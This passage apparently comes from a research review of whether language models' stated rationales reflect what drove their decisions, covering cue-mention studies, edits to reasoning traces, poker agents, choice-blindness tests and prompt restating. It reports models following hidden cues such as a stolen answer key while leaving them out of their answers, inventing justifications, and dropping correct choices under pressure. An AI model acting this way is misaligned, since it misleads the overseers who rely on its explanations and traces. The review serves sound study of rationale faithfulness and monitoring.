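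Young ran each question only once without a cue and didn't correct for answers that change by chance between runs. The temperature was 0, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found that this doesn't guarantee identical reruns on hosted models. Chance switches would affect the results most for weak cues. Each cue appeared in 5,976 runs, so if reruns alone moved 2% of answers to the cued option, they would account for about 120 switches. That is 18% of the switches for the cue about the model's earlier choice, but only 4% for the stolen answer key. The rate in the first row may be low partly because the cue didn't cause some of the switches.

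Models may also be more likely to mention a cue when it looks improper. Young suggests that training teaches them to flag rule-breaking, which would explain the high rates for the grader and the stolen key. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that found a more extreme pattern. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Reasoning traces and visible answers

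GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the cue in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its visible answers. Across all 12 models, the averages were about 87.5% for traces and 28.6% for visible answers.

A follow-up, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 cases by where the model mentioned the cue. The cue appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, only in the visible answer in 0.5%, in both in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. The follow-up describes its cases as answers that matched the cue, whether or not the model had switched. Read literally, this includes wrong answers the model would have given without the cue. But for the five written cues, the two studies have almost the same number of cases (10,276 and 10,320), so their definitions may not have differed much in practice.

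The zero for GPT-OSS-120B is mostly explained by the format of its replies. The prompt told the models to "select exactly one answer", and GPT-OSS-120B usually replied with a single letter. Young calls the zero suppression, but a reply of "B" contains no reasons, so it isn't a rationale, and leaving out the cue doesn't make it misleading. Likewise, a purchasing agent that replies "15 units ordered" hasn't hidden why it chose 15.

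When a model does give reasons, a reader will assume that they produced the answer. One question was about diabetic patients with catheters, and the cue pointed to option D. In its trace, DeepSeek-R1 noted that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. In its visible answer, it chose D and gave a medical argument about diluted urine that appears nowhere in the trace. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash attributed its choice partly to "the given information", without mentioning that the prompt described this information as coming from unauthorised access.

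Young read more than 60 cases and found that, for the models with the widest gaps, most of the answers that didn't mention the cue were just a letter. The paper doesn't give a count for each pattern, so it's unclear how often a visible answer gives reasons but leaves out the cue, which is the figure that matters for judging explanations. Some of the difference between models may also come from how much they write. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the cue in 72.5% of its visible answers, perhaps partly because it writes more explanation. A fairer comparison would prompt every model to give reasons.

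An operator who sees only the visible answers gets no warning that a distortion changed the decision, whether the model gives just a letter or invents an argument for its choice. If the model gives just a letter, the operator can request a rationale or read the trace, but it is harder to find a remedy for an invented argument.

### Counting mentions by keyword

The comparison of traces and answers relies on a keyword search. The keywords for the professor cue are "professor", "expert" and "authority". Those for the model's earlier choice include "consistent", and those for the metadata include "source". These are ordinary words, so a physics trace that calls a result "consistent with theory" would count as mentioning the model's earlier choice.

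Accidental matches inflate the figure for traces more than the figure for visible answers, because a trace may be thousands of words long, while an answer may be a single letter. An easy check would be to search the traces from the clean runs, which had no cue, so every match must be false. The search also misses paraphrases, as in Young's example of a trace that describes the questioner as knowledgeable but never uses the word "professor".

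Using a model instead of keywords to check whether rationales mention a cue helps, but the model makes its own errors. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that the model's judgments agreed with their own labels 80% of the time.

### Changing the input and reading the explanation

A cue that names an answer is an unusual kind of change. Other tests change the content of the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change.

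In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into short texts until a model's answer changed. In one example, the model had to say whether the statement "A tall person in a suit" follows from a description of a man in a black suit. It answered "neutral", meaning that the description neither supports nor contradicts the statement. When the statement was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is reasonable. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which the test counts as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

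The study's closest test to accidental noise inserted random adjectives and adverbs. At least one insertion changed the answer in 34% to 52% of cases, and 54% to 84% of the explanations for those changed answers didn't mention the inserted word. The 34% to 52% range overstates how fragile the models were, because each text got up to 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would need only a 2.6% to 4.5% chance of changing the answer to produce that range. The models were also versions of T5-base, which is very small by current standards. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reuses the random-word test with 20 insertions per text.

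Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. They hold that the explanation should mention the word anyway, since the answer changed when it appeared. A typo seems more likely to change the answer indirectly than directly. If "Firday" makes the purchasing agent misread the deadline as Monday, the faithful explanation is that the agent thought the deadline was Monday, and a search for "Firday" in the explanation would miss that.

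These tests classify each explanation as faithful or unfaithful. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes that others measure how faithful an explanation is. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compared how much each fact in a question affects the answer with how often the explanations cite it. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the candidate who was now a woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

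To turn this into a score, a second model rewrites the question so that one fact $C$ changes or disappears. The effect of the fact, $\text{CE}$, is the average difference between the distributions of answers before and after the rewriting. The explanation's claim, $\text{EE}$, is the share of explanations that present the fact as an influence. The faithfulness score for a question $x$ is the correlation between the two across all its facts:

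$$F(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x, C),\ \text{EE}(x, C)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the explanations cite the facts in proportion to their influence. On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The margins of error overlap, so the models' ranking is uncertain.

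Explanations can score well despite a serious omission. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. For GPT-3.5, the men's tasks had an effect of 0.37 and their wealth 0.28. The explanations always cited the tasks but cited wealth only 2% of the time. They still scored 0.72 because they correctly identified the strongest influence.

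The medical test is closer to truncation because it deletes facts from the question. For a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, deleting her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than deleting any other fact (an effect of 0.32). Claude's explanations never cited her mental state but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. The facts it cited were a poor match for the facts that affected its answers, but the test doesn't show whether a model would mention that a fact was missing. Fox and colleagues' judges were bad at noticing missing facts.

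### Was the change strong enough?

If an explanation says that a fact mattered, but changing the fact doesn't change the answer, the explanation may be false, or the change may have been too slight to matter. For example, an agent that orders 15 units "because the manager asked for 15" shouldn't change its order when the manager's name changes.

In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026) rated changes on a scale from 0 (doesn't interfere with the reasoning) to 3 (clearly shifts support from one option to another). Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of altered questions correlated at 0.89 with a human annotator's. A standard measure of distance in meaning had almost no correlation with the human ratings (−0.10), because it doesn't capture whether a difference is relevant to the answer. On this scale, more than half of the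 edits that earlier researchers had made to models' reasoning were weak.

Le and colleagues then altered questions for four small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Strong changes usually flipped the answer, as they should, but changes rated 0 often flipped more than 20% of answers too. Some of those flips may be ordinary variation, because the flip rates don't account for how often a model changes its answer when the same question is rerun.

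The flips at strength 0 are a problem for any test that checks whether rationales mention the distortion. The altered question supports the same answer as the original, so its content offers nothing new for a rationale to cite. An accurate rationale would say that different phrasing happened to produce a different answer, but a model that has seen only one version lacks the information to report this. Le and colleagues therefore present their results as a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness.

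### Explanations of noisy shopping histories

Online shops can use a language model to explain why they recommend a product, based on a customer's history. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how these explanations are affected by the kind of noise that occurs by accident. They damaged invented histories by adding random clicks, shuffling the order, mixing in another person's interests, replacing some purchases or deleting details such as ratings and dates. They kept the recommended product the same and compared the explanations before and after.

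The four models, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.492 and 0.532 on a scale where 1 means identical. The largest model scored highest. The researchers call this moderate robustness, but they do not report a score for two explanations of the same clean history. These might also score about 0.5, because the measure counts shared words and phrases, and a model rarely words an explanation the same way twice.

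The results at different severities make this explanation more likely. The average score was 0.533 with the mildest damage and 0.524 with the worst. If the damage caused most of the difference between rationales, worse damage should have lowered the score by more than this. These averages may not be reliable, because the paper gives an overall figure of 0.509 but no severity level averages below 0.517.

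The examples are more informative than the scores. After the researchers shuffled a customer's history, an explanation referred to overall preferences instead of the customer's "recent trend", which is sensible because the order no longer showed a trend. After they mixed sports products into the history of someone who bought beauty products, the explanation for a skincare recommendation mentioned the customer's "active lifestyle preferences". The model presented the noise as a reason, as Wang and colleagues reported of some agents.

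Since the product never changed, the study can't show whether a rationale mentions what changed a decision, but it shows that noise can alter the stated reasons when the decision stays the same.

### Typos, missing text and false tool results

None of these studies measures how often rationales mention typing errors, truncated messages or false tool results. The closest evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who read 30 failed runs and found no mention in any of them that the input might have been altered.

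Those records still don't show how often rationales acknowledge the distortion. An agent that accepted a corrupted value and wrote it into its reasoning mentioned the changed content without recognising that it was corrupted.

The rates at which rationales mention planted cues probably don't apply to accidental distortions, because these differ in what they leave for a model to mention. A false tool result looks like ordinary evidence, so a model may well cite it, for example by writing "the message asks for 50 units". When a message is truncated, the model can't quote the missing text. A typo supports no particular answer, and a model that overlooks it has no reason to mention it. Rationales might therefore mention false facts often and typos or missing text rarely, but this would need to be tested.

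In a simple test, an experimenter could give the purchasing agent clean and misspelt versions of each order several times, asking for its reasons every time. The experimenter would then find the orders where the decision differs between the two versions by more than it varies across reruns of the same version. A rationale should count as mentioning the distortion if it either cites the misspelt word or describes the misreading. The experimenter should record separately whether the agent recognised the damage.

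### What does a missing mention prove?

Barez and colleagues consider it serious when a reasoning trace omits a cue that changed the answer. They expect a trace to include every critical cause, such as this cue, though not every step of the model's computation. They classify a trace that argues for the cued answer without mentioning the cue as "actively misleading". They also worry about the consequences, because 21.7% of a sample of 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces used the traces as evidence of how a model works or of its safety.

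Zaman and Srivastava reply that a missing mention may mean only that the rationale is incomplete. A model's computation happens in many places at once, so a few sentences have to leave most of it out. In their cue tests on three models of up to 8 billion parameters, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention the cue. In other tests, which altered the reasoning or the model, many of those rationales did affect the answer.

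They also sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ rationales mentions the cue. If $n$ responses followed the cue and $c$ of those mention it, the chance is

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With the professor cue, this came close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. Extra samples made little difference for cues in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness under the professor cue is consistent with incompleteness.

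That result is weaker than it looks. If each rationale had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A model could therefore reach 0.9 even if 87% of its rationales don't mention the professor. Extra samples show that a model can mention the cue, but someone investigating a wrong order usually has only one rationale, which probably omits it.

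Both papers accept that a rationale can omit something that changed the answer, and they disagree mainly about what to call this. Barez and colleagues count the omission as a failure of faithfulness, but still recommend using traces for communication and monitoring. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a missing mention isn't enough to show that the stated steps played no part, though they don't claim that all traces are faithful.

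If a rationale doesn't mention a distortion, that may be only weak evidence that the distortion didn't change the decision. Suppose that typos changed 100 of 1,000 orders, and that the rationales mention the typo in 40 of those 100 and in none of the other 900. Typos changed 60 of the 960 orders whose rationales don't mention one, so the lack of a mention lowers the probability that a typo changed the order only from 10% to 6.25%. A rationale that does mention a typo gives an investigator a useful lead, which can be checked by running the order again with the spelling corrected.

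## Does the rationale produce the decision or justify it afterwards?

Both happen. Reasoning that a model writes before it decides can determine the decision, although on easy tasks the model often reaches the same answer whatever the reasoning contains. In experiments, an explanation written after the decision tends to support whatever decision appears in the model's record, including one the model never made.

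Checking whether a rationale mentions a cue shows what it leaves out, but not whether the reasons it gives affected the decision. To test that, researchers change the reasons and see whether the decision changes.

### Inserting an error into the trace

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, use a problem about a gamer called Mona, who joined 9 groups of four other players. Three of those players were people she had already met, so the answer is 9 × 4 − 3 = 33. The experimenters give a model the start of a solution that contains a mistake, "9 × 4 = 15", and ask the model to finish it. It can respond in three ways:

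- It ignores the mistake, carries on as if the line read 36, and answers 33.
- It corrects the mistake, for example by writing "wait, 9 × 4 is 36", and answers 33.
- It carries the mistake forward, subtracts 3 from 15, and answers 12.

An answer of 12 is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the result, because 12 is hard to reach any other way.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023. According to *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), Lanham's team cut traces short, paraphrased them and added mistakes. Cutting a trace short tests whether the model needs it, while adding a mistake tests whether the trace constrains what the model writes next. A model might need its trace for a long calculation and still be good at correcting mistakes in it.

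Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models, from Ministral 3B to GPT-5.2, on 100 arithmetic problems for each kind of damage to a partial solution. Wrong sums lowered accuracy by 50–60% in the small models and by much less in the large ones. Redundant steps lowered it by at most 6%, even in the smallest models. The partial solutions came from the dataset, so the experiment resembles an agent continuing another agent's work more than a model following its own reasoning.

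### Recovery through doubt

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own traces. They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The problems were 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic, and every model had solved all of them.

The researchers stopped each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. In most versions, they altered only the latest step. For instance, they added a wrong inference or a false mathematical fact, filled the step with random characters, or replaced it with a Wikipedia paragraph. The model then continued from each altered trace eight times.

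The models usually recovered. On most problems, at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer. Larger models did better, and early alterations did more harm than late ones. Recovery often involved a short expression of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovering from noise and misleading steps made some traces more than 200% longer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. It shortened the traces, reduced the number of expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy, even though the content was meant to stay the same. Von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that doubt helps models recover. But paraphrasing rewrote the whole trace so far, while the other alterations affected one step, and a model without special training in reasoning wrote the paraphrases. Accuracy may have fallen because the traces lost expressions such as "let me see", or because the models were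 worse at continuing from a long passage in an unfamiliar style.

The recovery rates probably also overstate how well the models recover in general. When all nine models can solve a problem, they have plenty of opportunity to find the right answer again, but they might not on a harder one.

### Does the trace matter more on hard tasks?

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) examined how difficulty affects the result. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, which produced 21,238 continuations. BIG-Bench Hard, in the last row of the table, is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

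| Questions | Normal accuracy | Error ignored | Error corrected | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the trace does not affect the model's answer when a task is easy for the model, but begins to as the task gets harder. The pattern also appears within MMLU, where every question has the same format. Gemma carried the error forward in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

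Difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, and the kind of error for only 0.8%. Yet the kind of error mattered in their results on multistep arithmetic, where Gemma carried a changed number forward in 64.5% of cases and a misleading sentence in only 18.6%. The 18.6% rate is below the MMLU average, although multistep arithmetic is at the top of their difficulty scale. An error seems to do much damage only when the task is hard and the error is part of the calculation.

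On BIG-Bench Hard, the automatic scoring misread some answers and wrongly counted the inserted mistake as "carried forward". Two people checked 35 of the cases counted as carried forward and judged that the model had ignored the mistake in 40% of them. In a random sample, the annotators put the share carried forward at 24% on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K. The benchmarks rank in the same order as under automatic scoring, but the differences between them are smaller.

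Training matters as well as difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of questions, yet it carried forward only 5.1% of errors on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. The low MMLU figure fits Jia and Mu's pattern, because MMLU was easier for this model than GSM8K (52.4% accuracy against 38.5%), though they describe the figure as a departure.

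The 3.9% for Gemma on GSM8K is far below the 50–60% loss that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report for small models on the same dataset. Their smallest models had 3 or 4 billion parameters, they used solutions the models hadn't written, and they didn't restrict the test to problems each model had already solved. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap. Neither figure is a reliable guide to how a different small model would behave.

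### Why recovery and indifference look alike

A model that ignores the false line "9 × 4 = 15" and a model that corrects it both answer 33. If the model writes "wait", it seems to have corrected the error. If it writes "36 − 3 = 33" without comment, it may have detected the error and corrected it silently, or it may never have used that line.

Jia and Mu had another model sort the continuations, but the results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Across four versions, the share of 15,336 correct continuations that the judge labelled "ignored" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. Two human annotators were much more consistent, agreeing on 97.4% of a separate set of 500 cases. Their labels suggest that the original judge had counted too many corrections. But the annotators classified only the text of the continuations, which doesn't establish what the model computed when writing them.

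The difference matters to anyone who reads traces to catch mistakes. Suppose the manager's message contains a request for 15 units, the purchasing agent's trace refers to 50, and the agent orders 15. The agent may have reread the message and corrected itself, in which case the trace was part of how it decided. But if it never used the trace, a correct trace for a later order won't show that the order is right.

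One way to separate the two is to measure the model's confidence as well as its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compare the margin between the right answer and its closest rival before and after they corrupt a step. With $m$ for the margin, their score is

$$\frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

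If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A score near zero means the corruption hardly affected the model's confidence, and a negative score means the model became more confident in the right answer.

On a set of logic problems called PrOntoQA, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3. Gemma 2 9B answered 99% of the problems correctly but scored −52.5, which means that corrupting its reasoning raised its margin by about half. Ye and colleagues regard Gemma's reasoning on this task as a justification added to an answer the model would have reached anyway.

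Their method has a weakness because they also delete every step after the corrupted one. On arithmetic problems, this removes the calculation that leads to the answer. Two of the models scored above 96 on arithmetic, but much of that loss might have occurred even if the last remaining step had been correct. Gemma's negative score is harder to dismiss, because the model became more confident even though it lost part of its reasoning and was given a false step.

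### Poker agents that break their own rule

Inserted errors show whether a trace can change a decision, but not whether a model's own conclusion follows from the reasons it gives. Wang's June 2026 study examines the second question with agents that play Texas Hold'em poker, where each reason can be expressed as a number.

An agent facing a bet needs two numbers. Its equity is its estimated chance of winning. The pot odds are the share of the final pot that it would have to pay:

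$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of calling}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of calling}}$$

With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, the pot odds are 10/25, or 0.40. The agents' rule was to fold if their equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Each agent had to write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines, and then submit an action in a format the game software could read.

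This makes it possible to check whether the action matches the stated decision and whether the decision follows from the stated numbers. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons at length before it answers.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicted the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Decision broke the agent's own rule | 11.3% | 3.1% |
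| **Causes of mistaken decisions** | | |
| Poor estimate of equity | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Broke its own rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close call | 28.8% | 40.1% |

The agents nearly always did what they had just said they would do. This is easy, because the model only has to repeat a word it wrote a moment earlier. When Wang instead used software to guess the decision from the agents' free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch for Haiku rose to 26.4%. Most of that mismatch was measurement error, because the software often picked an option that the agent had mentioned and then rejected.

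Broken rules were more common, at about one decision in nine for Haiku and one in 32 for DeepSeek-Reasoner. In one example, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule it had just restated required a raise, but Haiku called, explaining that its hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Haiku's rationale may still be faithful. The decision doesn't follow from the numbers, but Haiku gave a reason for departing from the rule, and that reason may be what led to the decision. Such a rationale might help an investigator find the cause of a strange decision.

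The true rates of rule-breaking could be somewhat higher. Wang looked for broken rules only among decisions that differed from a reference strategy, and put any decision with a poor equity estimate in a separate category, even if it also broke the rule.

Of Haiku's 218 rule violations, 99.5% were on the cautious side, such as calling when the rule was to raise. Wang argues that trouble with the arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions. The strength of that argument depends on how often the rule was to raise, since any departure from a raise is more cautious. A second test provides better evidence. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the violation rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. If the model couldn't do the comparison, that instruction shouldn't have helped so much.

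DeepSeek-Reasoner looks more consistent, but because it reasons in a separate trace before writing the four lines, it could choose a cautious action first and then report an equity low enough to justify it. About four-fifths of its larger errors in equity were underestimates, which fits this explanation, but a model that simply undervalues its hands would make the same errors. Changing the equity estimate inside the trace and checking whether the action changes would help distinguish the two explanations. The comparison also leaves out 38% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses, which ended before the model had written the required lines.

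### Asking for reasons changes the choice

Any study that asks a model for its rationale can change the decision by asking. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models pairs of gambles, with options such as a 70% chance of \$100 and a 30% chance of nothing. The models had to give their choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a mathematical explanation. The researchers compared these choices with those of a hypothetical player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff.

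Asking for an explanation had the most effect on conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning. A one-sentence explanation usually brought their choices closer to the imaginary player's. A mathematical explanation often moved them away again, even though working out an average payoff is a mathematical task. Ge and colleagues suggest that these models respond to the request by writing more without calculating any better. Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, because both kinds of explanation moved its choices further from the higher payoff.

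Four of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, made much the same choices whether or not they had to explain them. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed, as the conversational models' did, and two open-weight reasoning models changed theirs when asked for mathematics.

The experiment doesn't separate explaining before the choice from explaining after it. If the model writes its explanation first, the explanation itself can affect the choice. If the model chooses first, only the request for an explanation can affect the choice, perhaps because a model asked to justify its choice picks the option that is easier to defend. Finding out which happened would require fixing the order.

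Wang's poker results hint at the same effect. Haiku matched the reference strategy in 53.1% of decisions when it gave only an action and in 61.0% when it reasoned step by step first. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, which reasons under both prompts, the figures were 54.7% and 54.4%. Wang considers Haiku's differences between prompts suggestive at most, because decisions within the same hand aren't independent.

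A flip rate from runs without rationales may therefore not apply to runs with them. If the purchasing agent normally orders without comment, a test that always asks for its reasons measures a slightly different agent, one that has to explain its orders. The test can still be fair, as long as the agent explains itself after both the clean and the distorted messages.

### People who defend choices they didn't make

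People also give reasons for decisions they never made. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

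Wu repeated the test with text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each pair. For four of the pairs, the website then displayed the rejected reply as the person's choice and asked them to justify it. People objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps.

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant picked a reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. The website displayed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information" about that planet's brightness.

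The 91% figure may overstate how often the swaps fooled people. About 40% of the participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine described the manipulation in a later questionnaire although they hadn't objected to any swap. Some may have suspected a fault in the website and carried on. In other cases, the justification drew on the reply the person had originally picked, so the original choice still had some influence.

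### Telling a model that it chose the other option

In March 2026, Wu put a similar test to 15 models, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of replies, stated a preference and gave its reasons. The experimenter then responded in one of three ways:

- **False report.** The experimenter calmly told the model that it had preferred the reply it had rejected, and asked why that reply was better.
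- **Pressure.** The experimenter described the model's choice correctly, but called the other reply much better and asked the model to reconsider.
- **Control.** The experimenter used the same wording as in the false report, with the correct choice.

When the experimenter falsely told models that they had preferred a reply they had rejected, most noticed the error. Nine of the 15 models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. When a model did accept it, the new explanation could contradict the old one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised a reply as vague and unhelpful, then called it focused and clear after the experimenter said the model had preferred it.

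Pressure made models give up their choices far more often than a false report did. Among the 13 models that received the intended version of the pressure condition, the median model gave up its choice 91.4% of the time. This failure differs from choice blindness because the model had an accurate account of what it had chosen and abandoned the choice anyway.

The models also had an advantage over the people, because their first reply was still in the conversation. They could compare the false report with it, while the participants had only memory. Wu therefore ran a version in which the first reply gave a choice without reasons. Four of the 15 models then accepted the false report significantly more often. The largest reported increase was DeepSeek-R1's, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected the false report almost every time.

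Wu concludes that detection depends on shallow text matching. This fits some of the models, but not the six that detected false statements without any reasons to match against. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false statement about half the time when the only evidence against it was a short label recording the model's original choice. Models may need more than a bare record of their decision to reject a false description of it.

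Wu also reports that models accepted the false report more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak if it disagrees with a human rater's choice. A model can be very confident and still disagree with a person, so this isn't a good measure of how close the decision was.

### Explaining a choice from the record

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, September 2026) describes an experiment that removes the original choice. The prompt gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told each model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experimenter later asked which option it had chosen.

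The model had no secret choice to report. Such a model's internal state depends only on its fixed parameters and the text it has processed, and at "DONE" that text was identical in every run. The answers were spread across the ten options, so the differences must have arisen when the model answered the later question.

Shkolnikov then let the model pick an option at random from its own probabilities and added that pick to the conversation. From then on, the model favoured the same option in about 99% of cases. When asked why it had chosen, it gave reasons for whichever option the conversation contained. Those reasons can't have caused a secret choice, because the model hadn't made one.

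In a control, the prompt stated before the game began that the model had secretly chosen option 8 because the number was even. When asked later, the model gave that reason. Shkolnikov uses this control to show that a model can recover a reason that was fixed beforehand.

However, the control shows less than it may seem to, because the experimenter wrote both the choice of option 8 and the reason for it, that 8 is even. The model read this record correctly but hadn't made the decision it described. In both conditions, the model's explanation followed the text, whether or not the text described a real decision.

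The same thing could happen when distortion damages an agent's record. Suppose the purchasing agent orders 15 units, a faulty summary turns this into "ordered 50 units", and the shop manager asks the agent why it ordered 50. If the agent has only the summary, it can't know that it ordered 15. It may well reply that demand rises before a weekend, and it wouldn't be hiding anything. If the original order is still in the conversation, Wu's results suggest that many models would object. A saved copy of the agent's original reasons would also help, but only if the fault that changed the order didn't also change the reasons.

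Neither study tested a damaged order log, so we don't know how often agents would invent such reasons. But an explanation based on the summary isn't independent evidence that the summary is accurate. To find out how many units the agent ordered, the manager needs the supplier's copy of the order.

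## What makes decisions and rationales more reliable under distortion?

Most remedies that researchers have tested help when a message is messy but still contains the right information. When a message reads well but is wrong, the best-supported remedy is to get the information again through a channel the fault hasn't affected. There is very little evidence on whether any remedy makes rationales more faithful.

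### Restating the message first

A model can clean up a message before reasoning about it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, give the example of a couple who book a hotel at \$324 a night for five nights and get a 35% discount. The problem's sentences are out of order, some words contain stray symbols, and an irrelevant line mentions a free breakfast. A model that reasons directly from this text subtracts the value of the breakfast and answers \$832. If it first rewrites the problem without the breakfast, it takes 35% off \$1,620 and gets \$1,053. Earlier, *R³ Prompting* (2023) had models pick out the key sentences of a noisy problem and rephrase it before solving it.

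Zhang and colleagues wrote templates for 220 school maths problems and generated versions with five levels of noise. They kept the stray symbols out of the numbers, so the right answer never changed. They report gains of 2% to 12% from telling a model to restate the problem first, but in their full results, the instruction raised accuracy at the heaviest noise level by an average of only 1.7 percentage points across 14 models. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.9 points, while GPT-4o lost 2.3.

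The instruction adds only about 50 tokens per problem in the Qwen2.5 models, but it can lower accuracy on problems without noise. Seven of the 14 models did worse on these problems with the instruction, and Claude 3.5 fell from 88.0% to 83.6%. Models that reason at length had little to gain from it. Without the instruction, OpenAI's o3-mini lost only 2.5 points under the heaviest noise, so the benefit for today's strongest models is probably small.

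Training small models to restate problems had much larger effects. The team fine-tuned six models on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The paper summarises the gains as 4% to 13% for fine-tuning and 3% to 25% for reinforcement learning, but its results table shows gains of up to 22 and 36 percentage points, respectively. Llama 3.2 3B went from 12.5% to 34.8% after fine-tuning and to 48.4% after reinforcement learning.

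The same training also raised the model's accuracy on clean problems, from 23.0% to 49.5% and then 55.4%, so much of that gain isn't robustness. But the share of its accuracy that the model lost to noise also fell, from 46% to 30% and then 13%. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without the restating step, it reached 30.0% and 41.4% on the noisy problems, so restating added about 5 to 7 points. They also seem to have split the problems into training and test sets without separating them by template. If so, the models had practised on the test problems with different names and numbers.

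### When the clean-up adds an error

A step that cleans up distorted messages can add details that the message doesn't contain. For example, if it receives "ship units by Friday" and has information that the shop usually orders 15, it may write "Ship 15 units by Friday". The purchasing agent could have noticed the missing quantity in the original message and asked about it, but the cleaned-up version gives it no reason to ask. A clean-up step instructed to remove irrelevant details can also remove ones that matter, such as "approved by the manager".

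GSM-Noise doesn't test this, because its noise leaves every number intact. But one of its examples shows how a rewrite can resolve an ambiguity in the message. In a garbled problem, 48 classes visited a science centre on Monday, the same number on Tuesday, and three times as many on Wednesday. The rewrite adds that Wednesday's number was three times Monday's. This doesn't change the answer here, but it would have if Tuesday's number had been different.

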